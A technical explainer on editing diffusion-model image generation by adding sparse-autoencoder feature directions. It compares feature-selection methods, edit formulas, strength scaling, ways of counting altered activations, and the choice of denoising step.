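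*SharedSAE* uses one dictionary for four blocks and all 50 steps of SDXL 1.0. It rescales each block's updates to a common size, applies a small learned correction for each block, and adds a time-dependent offset to the features before keeping the 20 largest. The dictionary leaves 40% of the variance unexplained on average, compared with 49.2% for a set of separate SAEs in the style of Surkov and colleagues.

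That comparison isn't fair because the separate SAEs ran in their own one-step setting, so the two sets of SAEs reconstructed different activations. Surkov and colleagues also report much better figures for their own SAEs at $k = 20$, with only 21% to 34% unexplained. The table compares the $k = 20$ results, but small differences mean little because the models and test prompts differ.

| SAE | Diffusion model | What one dictionary covers | Features | Variance explained |
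|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surkov and colleagues | SDXL Turbo | One block, one-step runs | 5,120 | 67–79% |
| Tinaz and colleagues | Stable Diffusion v1.4 | One block at one time, prompted pass | 5,120 | 45–65% |
| *SharedSAE* | SDXL 1.0 | Four blocks, 50 steps | 10,240 | 55–64% |

No test compares the two kinds of dictionary on the same block of the same model with the same $k$. Still, nothing in the figures suggests that sharing a dictionary across denoising steps makes reconstruction much worse.

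For a one-step edit, I expect the choice between a dedicated SAE for that step and one shared across steps to depend on whether you already know which step to edit. If you do, a dedicated SAE is attractive because you need only one, and it has to fit only the activations you will edit. If you want to compare steps, a shared SAE is much better because you can add exactly the same vector at each step.

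### Starting from the feature: pictures and labels

The most direct way to find out what a feature stands for is to look at the pictures where it is most active. Surkov and colleagues average a feature's value over the grid:

$$a_i = \frac{1}{wh}\sum_{x,y} s_i(x,y)$$

where $w$ and $h$ are the width and height of the grid. They sort the pictures by $a_i$ and look at a sample from the top 5%. Because this is an average over the whole picture, it favours pictures in which the relevant thing is large or appears many times. A heatmap of $s_i$ over each picture shows which part the feature responds to.

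CLIP was used to check whether pictures in the top 5% for the same feature have something in common. For down.2.1, their average similarity was 0.76, compared with 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures from the same prompt. The same measure gave 0.65 for individual neurons and 0.58 for principal components.

Looking through 5,120 sets of pictures would take a long time, so GPT-4o also wrote a caption for each down.2.1 feature, such as "Eyewear: glasses and sunglasses" or "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". The captions for the other three blocks weren't good enough to use.

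The captions are also an imperfect guide to when features are active. When Surkov and colleagues generated pictures from the prompts closest to a feature's caption, the feature was active somewhere in the picture 60% of the time on average, compared with a baseline of 6%. The captions are therefore informative, but a search for "glasses" can find a feature that is inactive on many pairs of glasses. Some of the misses may occur because the diffusion model didn't draw what the prompt described.

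Tinaz and colleagues object that language models make mistakes about counts and positions, and that captioning is too expensive to use more than a few dozen pictures per feature. Their alternative, the concept dictionary, avoids captions:

1. Generate pictures from 40,000 prompts and record where each feature is active.
2. Run standard vision models on the finished pictures to tag the objects, find them and outline them. This gives a labelled mask for each object.
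3. Rescale each feature's activation map to run from 0 to 1, and count every position above 0.1 as active.
4. Compare the active area with each object mask. If the overlap is large enough, add the object's name to the feature's list.

Intersection over union (IoU) measures overlap as the area the two regions share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose a dog covers 40 grid positions, a feature is active at 50, and they share 36. The union is 40 + 50 − 36 = 54 positions, so the IoU is 36/54, or 0.67. This is above the threshold of 0.5, so the feature gets the label "dog". If they shared only 30 positions, the IoU would be exactly 0.5 and the feature would not get the label.

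You can search these lists for every feature labeled "dog", or average the word embeddings of each list and find the feature closest to some other word. But the labeling rule works better for features that cover whole objects. A feature for dogs' noses would overlap only slightly with the dog mask and would get no label unless the vision models also outlined the nose. Styles have no outline, which may be why Tinaz and colleagues also looked at top-activating pictures when they chose their cartoon and painting features.

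The labels are vaguer early in the run. Concept cohesion, a cosine distance score for the words on a feature's list, averaged 0.588 at $t = 1$ and 0.664 at $t = 0$, where a higher score is interpreted as a tighter list. The average similarity between different features' lists also fell from 0.433 to 0.344. Choosing a feature by its label is therefore more likely to give unexpected results at an early step.

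Several features often respond to the same region, such as the food in a bowl, so a concept may not have a single feature of its own. Other features are active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture shows. Tinaz and colleagues suspect that the SAE uses these to reduce its reconstruction error when it can't find $k$ meaningful features. A feature that is active along the top edge can be mislabeled "sky" if the training pictures usually have sky there.

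### Starting from the concept: the activation-contrast score

If you already know what you want to change, you can skip the labels and compare pictures with and without it. Cywiński and Deja score feature $i$ for concept $c$ at step $t$ as

$$\text{score}(i,t,c) = \frac{\mu_i^{+}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{+} + \delta} - \frac{\mu_i^{-}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{-} + \delta}$$

Here $\mu_i^{+}$ is the feature's average value at step $t$ on pictures with the concept, and $\mu_i^{-}$ is the average on pictures without it. The small constant $\delta$ only prevents division by zero. Each fraction is the feature's share of the total activity in the code, and the score is the difference between the two shares.

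Take an SAE with just three features and suppose we want the one for cats.

| Feature | Average, cats | Share | Average, no cats | Share | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.01 | +0.19 |
| B | 10 | 0.50 | 7 | 0.70 | −0.20 |
| C | 6 | 0.30 | 2.9 | 0.29 | +0.01 |

All three features are more active on the cat pictures, but the code as a whole is also twice as active on them. Once we divide by the totals, only A has a clearly larger share on the cat pictures. If we subtracted the averages instead, we would get 3.9, 3 and 3.1, and A would barely stand out.

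The score can undervalue a specific feature that is only weakly active. In the same example, a feature D that averaged 0.2 on cats and exactly 0 elsewhere would score about 0.01, the same as C, even though D responds only to cats and C responds to nearly everything. Favouring features that are both specific and strongly active is reasonable if you want to remove a concept, since a weak feature has little to remove. It's less obviously right if you want to add one, because then you choose the strength yourself.

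Very few features score highly. On a benchmark with 20 objects and 50 styles, Cywiński and Deja's threshold selected an average of 1.9 features per object, which is encouraging for single-feature edits. They also tested whether the selected features could identify the object in a picture, using activations from the pass without the prompt, and accuracy was high at most steps. However, the same number of randomly chosen features also did much better than guessing, so a feature can help identify an object without being specific to it.

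The score depends on $t$, so it makes sense to compute it at the step you intend to edit. Averaging over the whole run suits a window edit, but for a single-step edit it may select a feature mostly active at other steps.

The choice of comparison pictures also matters. If your cats are usually on sofas and your other animals are outdoors, a sofa feature will score well. *SharedSAE* uses pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, and excludes any feature that is active more than 90% of the time. Even so, the ranking depends on the random starting noise. With the same prompts but different seeds, the overlap between two top-10 lists (shared features divided by all features on either list) was 0.525, or about seven features in common. For the one-step SAEs it was 0.737, or between eight and nine. If you want just one feature, it makes sense to average over several seeds before choosing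 the top one.

### Using masks and classifiers

Baker refines this score in ESSI (Efficient Semantic Sparse Identification), which uses generated images rather than searching text labels. You give it the name of a concept, and it generates pictures of that concept with one-step SDXL Turbo. It then outlines the concept with the segmentation model SAM 3 and computes the contrast score only inside the outlines, so other objects, such as the sofa, don't affect the score.

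ESSI then chooses how many of the top features to keep. A simple classifier distinguishes positions inside the outline from those outside it, using only the top $n$ features. ESSI uses binary search to find the smallest $n$, up to 64, at which the classifier reaches 95% of its accuracy with all the features, so it needs only a handful of classifiers. It sets the edit strength with a second classifier, which works on the raw activations. For removal, it chooses the weakest edit after which this classifier still detects the concept at no more than 5% of the positions where it did before. Neither search generates new pictures.

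Baker compared ESSI with Cywiński and Deja's procedure for removing 20 kinds of object. The main measure averages how often the target object disappeared and how often other objects survived in pictures that should have stayed the same. With the automatic strength, ESSI scored 0.833 and Cywiński and Deja's features 0.850. When Baker instead chose the strength by generating pictures at several settings, the scores rose to 0.911 and 0.960.

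ESSI is worse at removal, but its feature selection takes about 9,000 times less computation than Cywiński and Deja's joint search for features and strength. Getting ESSI's better score also requires a search for the strength, which takes about 1,100 times as much computation as selecting the features. With that search included, ESSI takes only about eight times less computation than the joint search.

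Results for adding an object were mixed. Baker measured how much the edit changed a classifier's output for the intended object, relative to its average change for the other 19. When both methods reused the removal strength from the computationally intensive search, ESSI scored 2.64, the best result of any combination, and Cywiński and Deja's features scored 2.48. With automatically chosen insertion strengths, ESSI scored 1.99 and Cywiński and Deja's features scored 2.59.

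ESSI usually returns a set of features rather than one. You can edit only its top-ranked feature, but Baker's results don't measure how well that works. The object edits by Tinaz and colleagues don't measure single-feature editing either, because they add every feature whose list includes the object's name. Their style edits, however, use one feature each.

### Why a detector may not work as a control

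All these methods choose features by when they are active, which depends on the encoder. The edit adds a direction taken from the decoder's weights, so you can't predict from a good score how the edit will affect the rest of the network.

In a case study, Surkov and colleagues had the model draw a sloth professor in a tuxedo at a barbecue and examined the nine most active features in each block. In up.0.0, most of the features had top-activating pictures with a clear subject, such as party decorations, suit buttons or collars. When they strengthened or weakened each feature, six of the nine had the expected effect. The three that did not included a feature for pavilions. In mid.0, nearly all the features were easy to interpret, but most of the edits hardly changed the picture.

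Down.2.1 did much better. Surkov and colleagues gave the model an empty prompt, turned on one feature in that block with all the others off, and measured how well the resulting picture matched the feature's caption. The average CLIP similarity was 0.19, compared with 0.21 for pictures in which the feature was naturally active and 0.12 for random pictures. GPT-4o wrote the captions without access to the empty-prompt pictures, so this is good evidence that many of these features can produce what they detect. The test is generous, however, because nothing else in the block or the prompt competes with the feature.

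The effect of an edit can depend heavily on the prompt. Shabalin and colleagues found a feature in FLUX that was active on anime pictures. Adding it changed the style when the prompt was "A cartoon" but had no effect with a prompt like "A person", even though this was a window edit over the first five of seven steps. They suggest that features in later layers have little effect unless they relate to what the earlier layers have already built. Surkov and colleagues suspect something similar for up.0.0, where a feature for ears may work only if there is a head to attach them to.

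A feature may also produce something broader than the concept you used to find it. In *SharedSAE*, feature 6223 ranks among the top 10 for cats, dogs and horses, and is active on the animal's body. It would look like a cat feature if you compared cats only with furniture. The pictures without the concept should therefore include the most similar concepts, such as dogs, which also activate this feature.

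Finally, other parts of the network can undo the edit. Baker notes that even if a classifier at the edited block no longer detects the cat after the change, later blocks and the prompt can bring it back. This is a particular concern for one-step edits, because later steps still use the prompt but are not edited.

The solution is to use the scores only to make a shortlist, then test each candidate by adding it at the intended step. This doesn't take long, since testing ten features with five starting seeds requires 50 edited pictures and five unedited ones. At least some of the prompts should be unrelated to the concept, because a feature that works only on "A cartoon" will otherwise seem to turn any picture into anime.

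## Making the edit and counting the activations it alters

Adding a feature takes one line of code. The rest of the procedure lets you compare the edited run with an unedited one.

```
inputs: prompt c, starting noise x_T, step t_edit, layer L,
        feature direction f, edit strength a, mask M

# unedited run
x = x_T
for t in steps:
    save x
    run the network on (x, t, c) and save its activations
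    x = sampler update

# edited run
x = the x saved at t_edit
for t in steps, from t_edit onwards:
    run the network on (x, t, c) and save its activations
        if t == t_edit, then at layer L, before the next layer runs:
            for every position p in M:  h[p] = h[p] + a * f
    x = sampler update

compare the saved activations and the two finished images
```

The edited run can start at the edited step because it is identical to the unedited run up to that point. If the sampler adds random noise, the edited run has to reuse the noise stored from the unedited run.

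You attach a small function (a hook) to the layer, and it runs every time the layer does. A hook that doesn't check the step repeats the edit at every remaining step, which makes it a window edit. The hook also has to check the pass, because a lot of code runs the prompted and empty-prompt passes as one batch, and a hook that doesn't distinguish them edits both.

### Decode the changed code, or add only the difference

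Suppose the SAE gives feature $i$ the value $s_i$ at some grid position, and you want it to be $s_i'$. The obvious approach is to change that entry of the code, decode, and put the result back into the model. The decoder is linear, so this gives

$$W_{dec}\,s' + b_{pre} = \hat h + (s_i' - s_i)\,f_i$$

The reconstruction $\hat h$ differs from the real activation $h$ by the reconstruction error $e = h - \hat h$, and substituting that in gives

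$$h' = h - e + (s_i' - s_i)\,f_i$$

Decoding therefore makes two changes at once. It moves the feature as intended, but it also deletes everything that the SAE failed to capture, and the deletion happens even if you leave the feature at its old value. To avoid this, keep the original activation and add only the difference:

$$h' = h + (s_i' - s_i)\,f_i$$

The reconstruction error is large enough that it would obscure the effect of a subtle edit. At the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion v1.4, in the middle of the run, the $k = 20$ SAE that Tinaz and colleagues trained leaves 43% of the variance unexplained. Because distance scales with the square root of variance, decoding an unchanged code shifts a typical activation vector by about two-thirds of its usual distance from the mean. In SDXL Turbo, Surkov and colleagues replaced the update of down.2.1 with its $k = 20$ reconstruction and edited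 nothing else. This changed the average pixel by 56 out of a possible 765, summed over the three colour channels.

Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, derive the same formula for a feature that they multiply by a factor $\gamma$:

$$h' = h + (\gamma - 1)\,s_i\,f_i$$

At $\gamma = 1$ this returns exactly the original activation, but the decoding route does not. It also lets you set the feature to a negative value.

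They edit the vectors that enter the last layer of a vision encoder, a network that turns a picture into vectors, so their edits don't involve denoising. The last layer then runs as usual, and a separately trained decoder turns its output back into a picture. They chose this setup partly because they think repeated denoising makes it less certain that the final picture reflects the edited feature.

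To test whether such pictures help explain a feature, they asked a language model which of two new photographs activates it more. On bird photographs encoded with DINOv3, accuracy was 73.0% when the model saw examples with high and low activation, and 74.8% when it also saw the edited pictures. On the more general ImageNet photographs, adding the edited pictures lowered accuracy slightly, from 76.9% to 76.2%. So seeing an edit adds a little information about closely related categories, but most of the useful information comes from good examples.

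*Look But Don't Touch with Sparse Autoencoders for Unlearning in Diffusion Models* (Cassano, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods, which are each used in diffusion models. SAeUron and its supervised successor SAEmnesia replace the activation with the decoded code, while the edits with the SDXL Turbo SAEs add a direction to the original activation. Replacing the activation also removes the reconstruction error, so when someone reports that they "changed one feature", it matters which method they used.

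The difference formula covers several kinds of edit:

| Aim | Vector to add | Effect where the feature is inactive |
|---|---|---|
| Set the feature to $v$ | $(v - s_i)\,f_i$ | Adds $v f_i$ |
| Turn it off | $-s_i\,f_i$ | None |
| Multiply it by $\gamma$ | $(\gamma - 1)\,s_i\,f_i$ | None |
| Add a fixed amount $a$ | $a\,f_i$ | Adds $a f_i$ |

Adding a fixed amount is the only edit that can be made without running the encoder, and the only one whose size doesn't depend on the picture.

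Multiplying a feature can easily change it more than intended. Surkov and colleagues write $\beta$ for $\gamma - 1$, so $\beta = -1$ removes a feature. Their case study describes features as turned off at $\beta = -6$, which actually sets them to minus five times their original value. Their SAE's code never contains negative values, so such values have no learned meaning, and the resulting pictures may differ from those the model would produce if the feature were absent.

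### A formula that leaves out the old value

Tinaz and colleagues give a good example of how easily the old value gets lost. They want an object to appear only in a chosen region, such as the top-left quadrant. They first describe this as a change to the code: set the object's features to $\beta$ inside the region and to zero everywhere else. They then write it as a change to the activations, which for one feature is

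$$h' = \begin{cases} h + \beta f & \text{inside the region} \\ h - f & \text{outside} \end{cases}$$

They call the two forms equivalent, but they aren't. By the difference formula, the edit they describe would be

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + (\beta - s)\,f & \text{inside the region} \\ h - s\,f & \text{outside} \end{cases}$$

Inside the region, the printed formula sets the feature to $s + \beta$ instead of $\beta$. This hardly matters at the strengths they used, because they multiply $\beta$ by the norm of the whole local code, which no single entry can exceed. At $\beta = 4{,}000$, their setting for the early stage, the old value changes the result by at most one part in 4,000.

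The error matters more outside the region. If the feature's value there is 30, the printed formula lowers it only to 29, when it should be 0. If the feature is inactive, the formula lowers its value to −1, when it should leave it unchanged. So if the experiments followed the printed formula, the edits barely removed the object from the rest of the picture and worked almost entirely by adding it where it was wanted.

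### Choosing a scale for the strength

The size of an edit depends on the length of the feature direction as well as the edit strength. Surkov and colleagues give all their directions length 1, so an edit strength of 5 adds a vector of length 5 at each position. If an SAE's directions have other lengths, dividing each direction by its length first makes the strength equal the length of the added vector.

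Even then, the same number can be a large edit in one place and a small one in another. Surkov and colleagues used an absolute strength of 240 in one set of local texture edits at up.0.1. Whether that is a lot depends on how long the activation vectors there usually are. There are several ways to make the strength relative to something:

- **The feature's usual value.** For their tests on an empty prompt, Surkov and colleagues multiply the direction by the feature's average value when it is active. They then multiply by $k$, to make up for the other features, which they had switched off.
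- **The local code.** Tinaz and colleagues found that the same strength didn't work equally well for different objects, so they multiply it by the norm of the SAE's code at each position, $\lVert s \rVert$.
- **The whole layer.** In a second kind of edit, Gu and colleagues set the total length of the change, added up over all the edited positions, to a chosen fraction of the norm of all the activations together. Two methods then have the same budget, however many positions each of them edits.

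Scaling the edit to the local code makes it stronger where the code's values are large and weaker where they are small. If the active directions are roughly at right angles, $\lVert s \rVert$ is about the length of the decoded vector without its offset. A strength of 1 would then add as much of one feature as there is of all the others combined.

By that reading, the 4,000 that Tinaz and colleagues report is very large. For style edits they use a different rule, which divides $\beta$ among the positions in proportion to their code norms, so their $\beta$ of 10 over 64 positions averages about 0.16 per position. The two strengths are not on the same scale, and the printed values are so far apart that anyone repeating the work would do better to check the released code than to rely on the formulas.

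A simple solution is to report the ratio $\lVert a f \rVert / \lVert h \rVert$, the length of the added vector divided by the length of the activation it changes. You can calculate it for any of these rules, and it has the same meaning in every layer.

### Where to apply it: masks and guidance

A mask $M$ has a 1 at each position to edit and a 0 elsewhere, so the edit becomes $h_p' = h_p + a\,M_p f$. In Surkov and colleagues' tool, the user paints the mask by hand. Gu and colleagues compute it from the feature's activation map, ranking the positions by the feature's value and keeping the smallest set that holds at least 80% of the total, with a minimum of four positions. This leaves out the faint activity that many features have across the rest of the picture. The ranking method can't be used to add a feature that isn't active yet, since there are no activations to rank.

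Cassano and colleagues instead mark every position where at least one of the concept's features is above its average for that step. This mask proved too tight for removing objects. With SAeUron's features, overwriting the marked positions at every step with activations from unmarked ones made the object disappear in 49% of cases. Widening the mask by one position in each direction raised that to 85%, but it also changed more of the picture, and a classifier then recognised the style correctly 87% of the time, down from 98%. An object evidently affects activations beyond the positions where its features are clearly active, so a tight mask may miss some of them.

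With guidance, the network runs once with the prompt and once without, so the edit can differ between the two passes. SDXL Turbo doesn't use guidance by default, so there you just add the feature. Surkov and colleagues compared three edits in the SDXL base model, using a feature for tiger texture. Adding the feature in both passes produced no visible tiger texture, even at twice the strength of the other two edits. Adding it only in the pass with the prompt worked, and also subtracting it in the pass without the prompt worked best.

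The guidance formula predicts roughly this, since its factors for the three options are 1, $1+w$ and $1+2w$. Doubling the strength in both passes only raises the first factor to 2.

Tinaz and colleagues edited with an SAE trained on the prompted pass. They suspect that the skip connections and the unedited empty pass both weakened their edits. For a small edit, however, the formula suggests that leaving the empty pass unedited strengthens the effect, because a shift in the prompted prediction alone comes out about eight times larger at their guidance scale of 7.5. A very large edit may behave differently, but the skip connections are probably the more likely cause.

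Editing only the prompted pass is a sensible default for a one-step edit that should alter as few activations as possible. Adding in one pass and subtracting in the other gives a stronger effect for the same $a$, but doubles the number of activations you edit directly.

### One feature is not one activation

How many activations does such an edit alter? The answer can be 64 or 32,768 for the same edit, depending on where you count.

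The edit directly changes one entry of the SAE's code at each edited position, so it changes 64 entries if you edit the whole 8 by 8 bottleneck and 16 if you edit a quarter of it. Ijishakin and colleagues count this way when they refer to a "single neuron".

In the edited layer, each of the $d$ activations at an edited position changes by $a f_j$, where $f_j$ is the matching entry of the feature direction. Because the direction is usually dense, editing all 64 positions of the face model's 512-channel bottleneck can change all 32,768 activations, and editing 16 positions can change 8,192. The bottleneck of Stable Diffusion v1.4 has 1,280 channels at 64 positions, or 81,920 activations. An SDXL Turbo block with 1,280 channels on a 16 by 16 grid has 327,680.

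Most of those changes may be tiny, so a useful count needs a threshold $\tau$ and includes only the numbers that move by more than that. Suppose the direction has length 1 and its entries look roughly like draws from a normal distribution. Their squares add up to 1, so each has a typical size of $1/\sqrt d$. The share of numbers that pass the threshold is then

$$P\left(|Z| > \frac{\tau\sqrt d}{a}\right)$$

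where $Z$ is a standard normal variable. With 512 channels and a threshold of 0.1, the cut-off is $2.26/a$. At strength 2 that is 1.13, and a normal variable lies further from zero than this about 26% of the time. At strength 5 the cut-off is 0.45, and the share is about 65%.

| Threshold | Strength 2 | Strength 5 | Strength 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 91% | 96% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 26% | 65% | 82% |
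| 0.5 | 0% | 2% | 26% |

The edit adds the same vector at every position, so the same channels pass the threshold everywhere. At strength 2 and a threshold of 0.1, about 132 channels pass, which is 8,448 activations over the whole bottleneck or 2,112 over a quarter of it. At strength 5, 333 channels pass, which is 21,312 activations over the whole bottleneck or 5,328 over a quarter of it.

If you have the SAE, you can count the entries of $f$ that are larger than $\tau/a$ in absolute value instead of assuming the entries are normal. This doesn't require running the diffusion model. A direction concentrated in a few channels will give a lower count. For any direction of length 1, fewer than $(a/\tau)^2$ channels can pass the threshold, since otherwise the squares of their entries would add up to more than 1. At strength 2 and a threshold of 0.1, the limit is 400 of the 512 channels. At strength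 5 it is 2,500, which is more than the number of channels and so doesn't restrict the count.

The table shows that the strength 5 edit alters 96% of the layer or 2% of it, depending on the threshold. Whether a change counts as large also depends on the typical size of the activations. In the Stable Diffusion v1.5 layer that Cassano and colleagues studied, most activation vectors have a norm of around 100. If such a vector has 1,280 entries, their typical size is about 2.8, and a change of 0.1 is small. In a layer where the typical size is 0.2, the same change would be half the typical size. I would therefore set the threshold as a fraction of each channel's standard deviation over a set of unedited pictures.

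Even with a well-chosen threshold, this count isn't evidence that the feature is special, because it measures only the size of the edit and how it is spread over the channels. A random direction of the same length, with similarly distributed entries, alters just as many activations in the edited layer. Testing whether the direction matters requires measuring the edit's effects later in the network.

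### Counting in the re-encoded code

One way to make the count more meaningful is to run the SAE's encoder on the edited activation and compare the new code with the original one. You might expect only the edited feature to differ. But the encoder computes a score for each feature from the whole activation vector, so adding $a f_i$ shifts the score of feature $j$ by

$$a\;(w_j \cdot f_i)$$

where $w_j$ is the row of the encoder matrix for feature $j$. A dictionary with thousands of features in 512 or 1,280 dimensions can't have them all at right angles, so some of the other scores will move too.

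With TopK, the original and new codes each have at most $k$ non-zero entries at each position. An entry that is zero in both hasn't changed, so at most $2k$ entries can differ per position. That is 40 for the SAEs with $k = 20$, or 2,560 over an 8 by 8 grid. For Surkov and colleagues' $k = 160$, it is 320 of the 5,120 entries at each position.

For example, suppose $k = 2$ and we add feature D at strength 6. D's direction overlaps slightly with the encoder rows for features A and C.

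| Feature | Score before | Score after | Code before | Code after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5.6 | 5 | 5.6 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4.8 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 6 | 0 | 6 |

Three entries of the code differ, within the limit of four. One of them is B, whose score didn't change. B dropped out only because D took its place among the top two. C's score rose by 1.8, but this change isn't counted because C's entry in the code is zero both times. Comparing the scores before TopK avoids both problems, but then the limit of $2k$ no longer applies.

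The limit also depends on the encoder choosing $k$ features at each position separately. Cywiński and Deja train with a variant that takes the $B \times k$ largest values across a batch of $B$ vectors, so one position can have more than $k$ active features and another fewer. If the encoder still selects across the batch when you count, an edit at one position can change the code at another position whose activations have not changed. A ReLU SAE has no such limit.

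An SAE can also misrepresent large edits and subtractions. Mayne (2024), in *Can Sparse Autoencoders Be Used to Decompose and Interpret Steering Vectors?*, found that SAEs give misleading decompositions of steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a language model's activations. This happens for two reasons. The vectors lie outside the range of inputs that the SAE was designed for, and they can point in the negative direction of a feature, which the SAE's code can't represent.

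Encoding an edited activation is a milder case, since most of the vector is still ordinary activation. But if you push a feature to minus five times its old value, the new code will show it as zero, the same as if you had removed it exactly. After a very strong edit, the encoder also receives a vector unlike any in its training data.

If you used the decoding route, some entries in the code may differ even with no edit, because the encoder won't necessarily return the original code when you give it the SAE's own reconstruction. You can separate this effect from the edit's by comparing against an activation that you decoded without changing any feature.

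### Counting in later layers and later steps

Everything before the edited layer at the edited step should be identical in the two runs. Any difference there means the runs aren't properly paired, perhaps because they used different noise.

After the edited layer, the change spreads quickly because convolutions mix channels and neighbouring positions, and self-attention connects all positions. At the next step the noisy image is different, so the down path changes too, and from then on the skip connections carry altered activations. With a threshold of zero, you would soon count nearly every activation in the network as altered.

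The totals also get large. Editing the 25th of 50 steps in the face model leaves 25 later steps with 32,768 bottleneck activations each, or 819,200 in all, before counting any other layer. The share of activations that passes the threshold at each step is more informative, and it should fall towards zero if the model is undoing the edit. The threshold has to suit each step because the activations can vary much more at one step than at another.

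Counting SAE features in later layers gives smaller, more readable numbers. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) does this for four language models. For each of 300 features per model, Duan added the feature's direction at strength 1 at the last token of a text, then encoded a later layer with a second SAE. The count is the number of later-layer features whose activation changed by more than 0.05, averaged over many texts. It covers only a fixed set of frequently active features, so it would miss an effect on a rare one.

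Duan's main measure divides this count by the size of the change in the model's output, because otherwise a feature that does nothing would look clean. In Llama-3.1-8B, editing features that Duan had predicted to be clean altered 0.21 later features per unit of output change, against 0.28 for those predicted to be messy. At the average output change of about 12.8, that is roughly three or four altered features on the panel, four layers after the edit.

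The predictions came from properties that you can compute before making any edit. In GPT-2 small, the best single predictor was how close a feature's direction lies to those of its nearest neighbours in the dictionary, which had a rank correlation of 0.47 with the later count. In Llama, the best was the direction's immediate effect on the output. In GPT-2, the features predicted to be clean had a smaller advantage in this count at strength 2 than at strengths 0.5 and 1, so a feature that looks clean in a weak edit may not be clean in a strong one.

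The method would apply to a diffusion model almost unchanged, with grid positions replacing word-pieces and a measure of image change replacing the output. It is unclear whether the numbers would be as small, because a one-step image edit passes through the whole network again at every later step, while Duan measured only a few layers past the edit.

To count altered activations at later steps, you need an SAE that works at those steps. With a separate SAE for each step, you can count how many activations differ at that step, but to follow a particular feature across steps you need a shared dictionary. Surkov and colleagues' SAEs may also work, since they produce very similar codes at neighbouring steps of the SDXL base model for most of the run.

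A feature's activity changes during a run even without an edit. *SharedSAE* describes activity related to a concept moving from the early down-path blocks to intermediate and later blocks as denoising proceeds. A feature that fades at the edited block after the edit might have faded there anyway, so its activity should always be compared with the unedited run at the same step and block, not with earlier steps of the edited run.

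### What to report with a count

A count is easy to interpret if it comes with the threshold and its unit, the layer, the positions, the pass, the step, and the change in norm. For the worked example, the report might read, "At step 25 of 50, in the prompted pass, we added the feature at strength 2 to all 64 bottleneck positions. This changed 8,448 of the layer's 32,768 activations by more than 0.1."

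The norm belongs there because it can behave quite differently from the count. After the edit it is

$$\lVert h + a f \rVert = \sqrt{\lVert h \rVert^2 + 2a\,(h \cdot f) + a^2}$$

If an activation vector has a norm of 100 and the feature direction is at right angles to it, an edit of strength 5 raises the norm only to 100.1, although about two-thirds of the numbers in the 512-channel example change by more than the threshold of 0.1. An edit of strength 240 raises the norm to 260. When Cassano and colleagues applied SAE edits strong enough to remove objects, some vectors reached norms of around 1,000, which is one sign of an out-of-distribution activation. I would also report the length of the change, since a large edit can turn the vector without making it much longer. For a direction of length 1, the change has length $a$ at each position and $a\sqrt m$ over $m$ positions, so the edit in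 the example has a total length of 16.

Every count also needs a control, which is a second unedited run from the same noise, compared with the first in the same way. Ideally the control count is zero, but graphics cards don't always add numbers in the same order, so two identical runs can differ slightly, and later steps may amplify the difference. If some activations differ by more than your threshold between the two unedited runs, either the threshold is too low for that step or you need to switch the software to a deterministic mode.

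The rerun shows only that the edit caused the change. Adding a random direction of the same length at the same positions, then counting the altered activations in the later layers, tests whether the choice of feature mattered. A stricter control is an edit of the same form that shouldn't affect the attribute. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this in language models, using the difference formula to copy the values of five features from one sentence into another. An edit succeeds if copying from a donor sentence changes which verb the model ranks higher and copying from a control sentence doesn't. In GPT-2, the best of four sets of features succeeded 9% of the time and a random set never did. The control edits never changed the verb.

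For images, you could make two edits at the same step, one with the feature's value from a picture that has the attribute and one with its value from a picture that doesn't. If you are adding a smile, the second picture would be another face that isn't smiling. If both edits alter about the same number of later activations, most of those changes probably have little to do with the smile.

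## Choosing the denoising step

The same feature can move an object, change the style or do almost nothing, depending on when in the run you add it. Tinaz and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on timing. They edited Stable Diffusion v1.4 at three stages of a 50-step run, repeating each edit throughout a stage, so their results help you choose a stage but don't show whether editing at one step within it would be enough.

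### Layout settles before style

The rough layout of a picture is already detectable at the first step. Tinaz and colleagues took 5,000 new prompts and tried to predict where the object for each noun would end up. At each grid position, they took the objects listed for the most active features, turned them into a word embedding, and marked the position if the embedding was close enough to the noun. At the bottleneck at $t = 1$, the average IoU between the predicted regions and the objects in the finished pictures was about 0.26. For two regions of equal size, this means about 41% of each overlaps the other. The bottleneck is halfway through the network, so the information is there before the first step has produced any output.

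An IoU of 0.26 is modest, and it would be easier to judge beside the score from always guessing the centre of the picture, which would also be above zero. The predictions improve until about $t = 0.5$ and then level off, which suggests that the layout is mostly settled by then. Some of the levelling-off comes from the reference outlines, which are often less accurate than the predictions late in the run.

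With DDIM, the prompt and the starting noise determine the whole picture, so it makes sense that the first step contains information about the layout. *Weighted Adjoint Matching* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model that has two output classes. Under deterministic sampling, the starting noise fixes the class. With a "memoryless" sampler, which adds so much fresh noise that the start no longer matters, the class is not determined until a limited window of time during sampling. But even if you can predict a layout from the starting noise, you may still be able to change it.

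Tinaz and colleagues tried to confine a bee, a book or a dog to one quadrant of the picture. In the early stage of denoising this worked, and objects they didn't edit, such as a flower, were preserved. In the middle stage the objects stayed where they were and the pictures became distorted. In one case the book didn't move, but a tea cup in the target quadrant turned into a book. In the final stage only small local details changed.

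Style edits follow a different pattern. Editing the cartoon feature changed the composition in the early stage, the style in the middle stage, and only minor details of texture in the final stage, even at high strengths. In the workshop version of the paper, Tinaz and colleagues also tried four early features that were most strongly activated by comic covers, computer screens, books and game art. Each feature gave the pictures similar patterns of lines and edges but no consistent artistic style. Tinaz and colleagues suggest that the "books" feature may respond to book-like shapes rather than actual books.

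They then measured success on larger sets. For layout, they tested ten objects and used CLIPSeg, a model that finds a named object in a picture, to check whether the object's centre of mass was in the intended quadrant. Random placement would succeed 25% of the time. For style, they used 1,000 prompts with three features per stage, and counted an edit as successful if it increased the picture's CLIP similarity to the concept at all.

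| Stage | Object in the intended quadrant | Style edit successful | Average gain in CLIP similarity | Change in the picture from the style edit (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 80% | 69% | +0.007 | 0.653 |
| Middle | 35% | 93% | +0.021 | 0.385 |
| Final | 23% | 78% | +0.006 | 0.114 |

The paper's text swaps the early and final style success rates, but its table of results for each feature supports the figures above.

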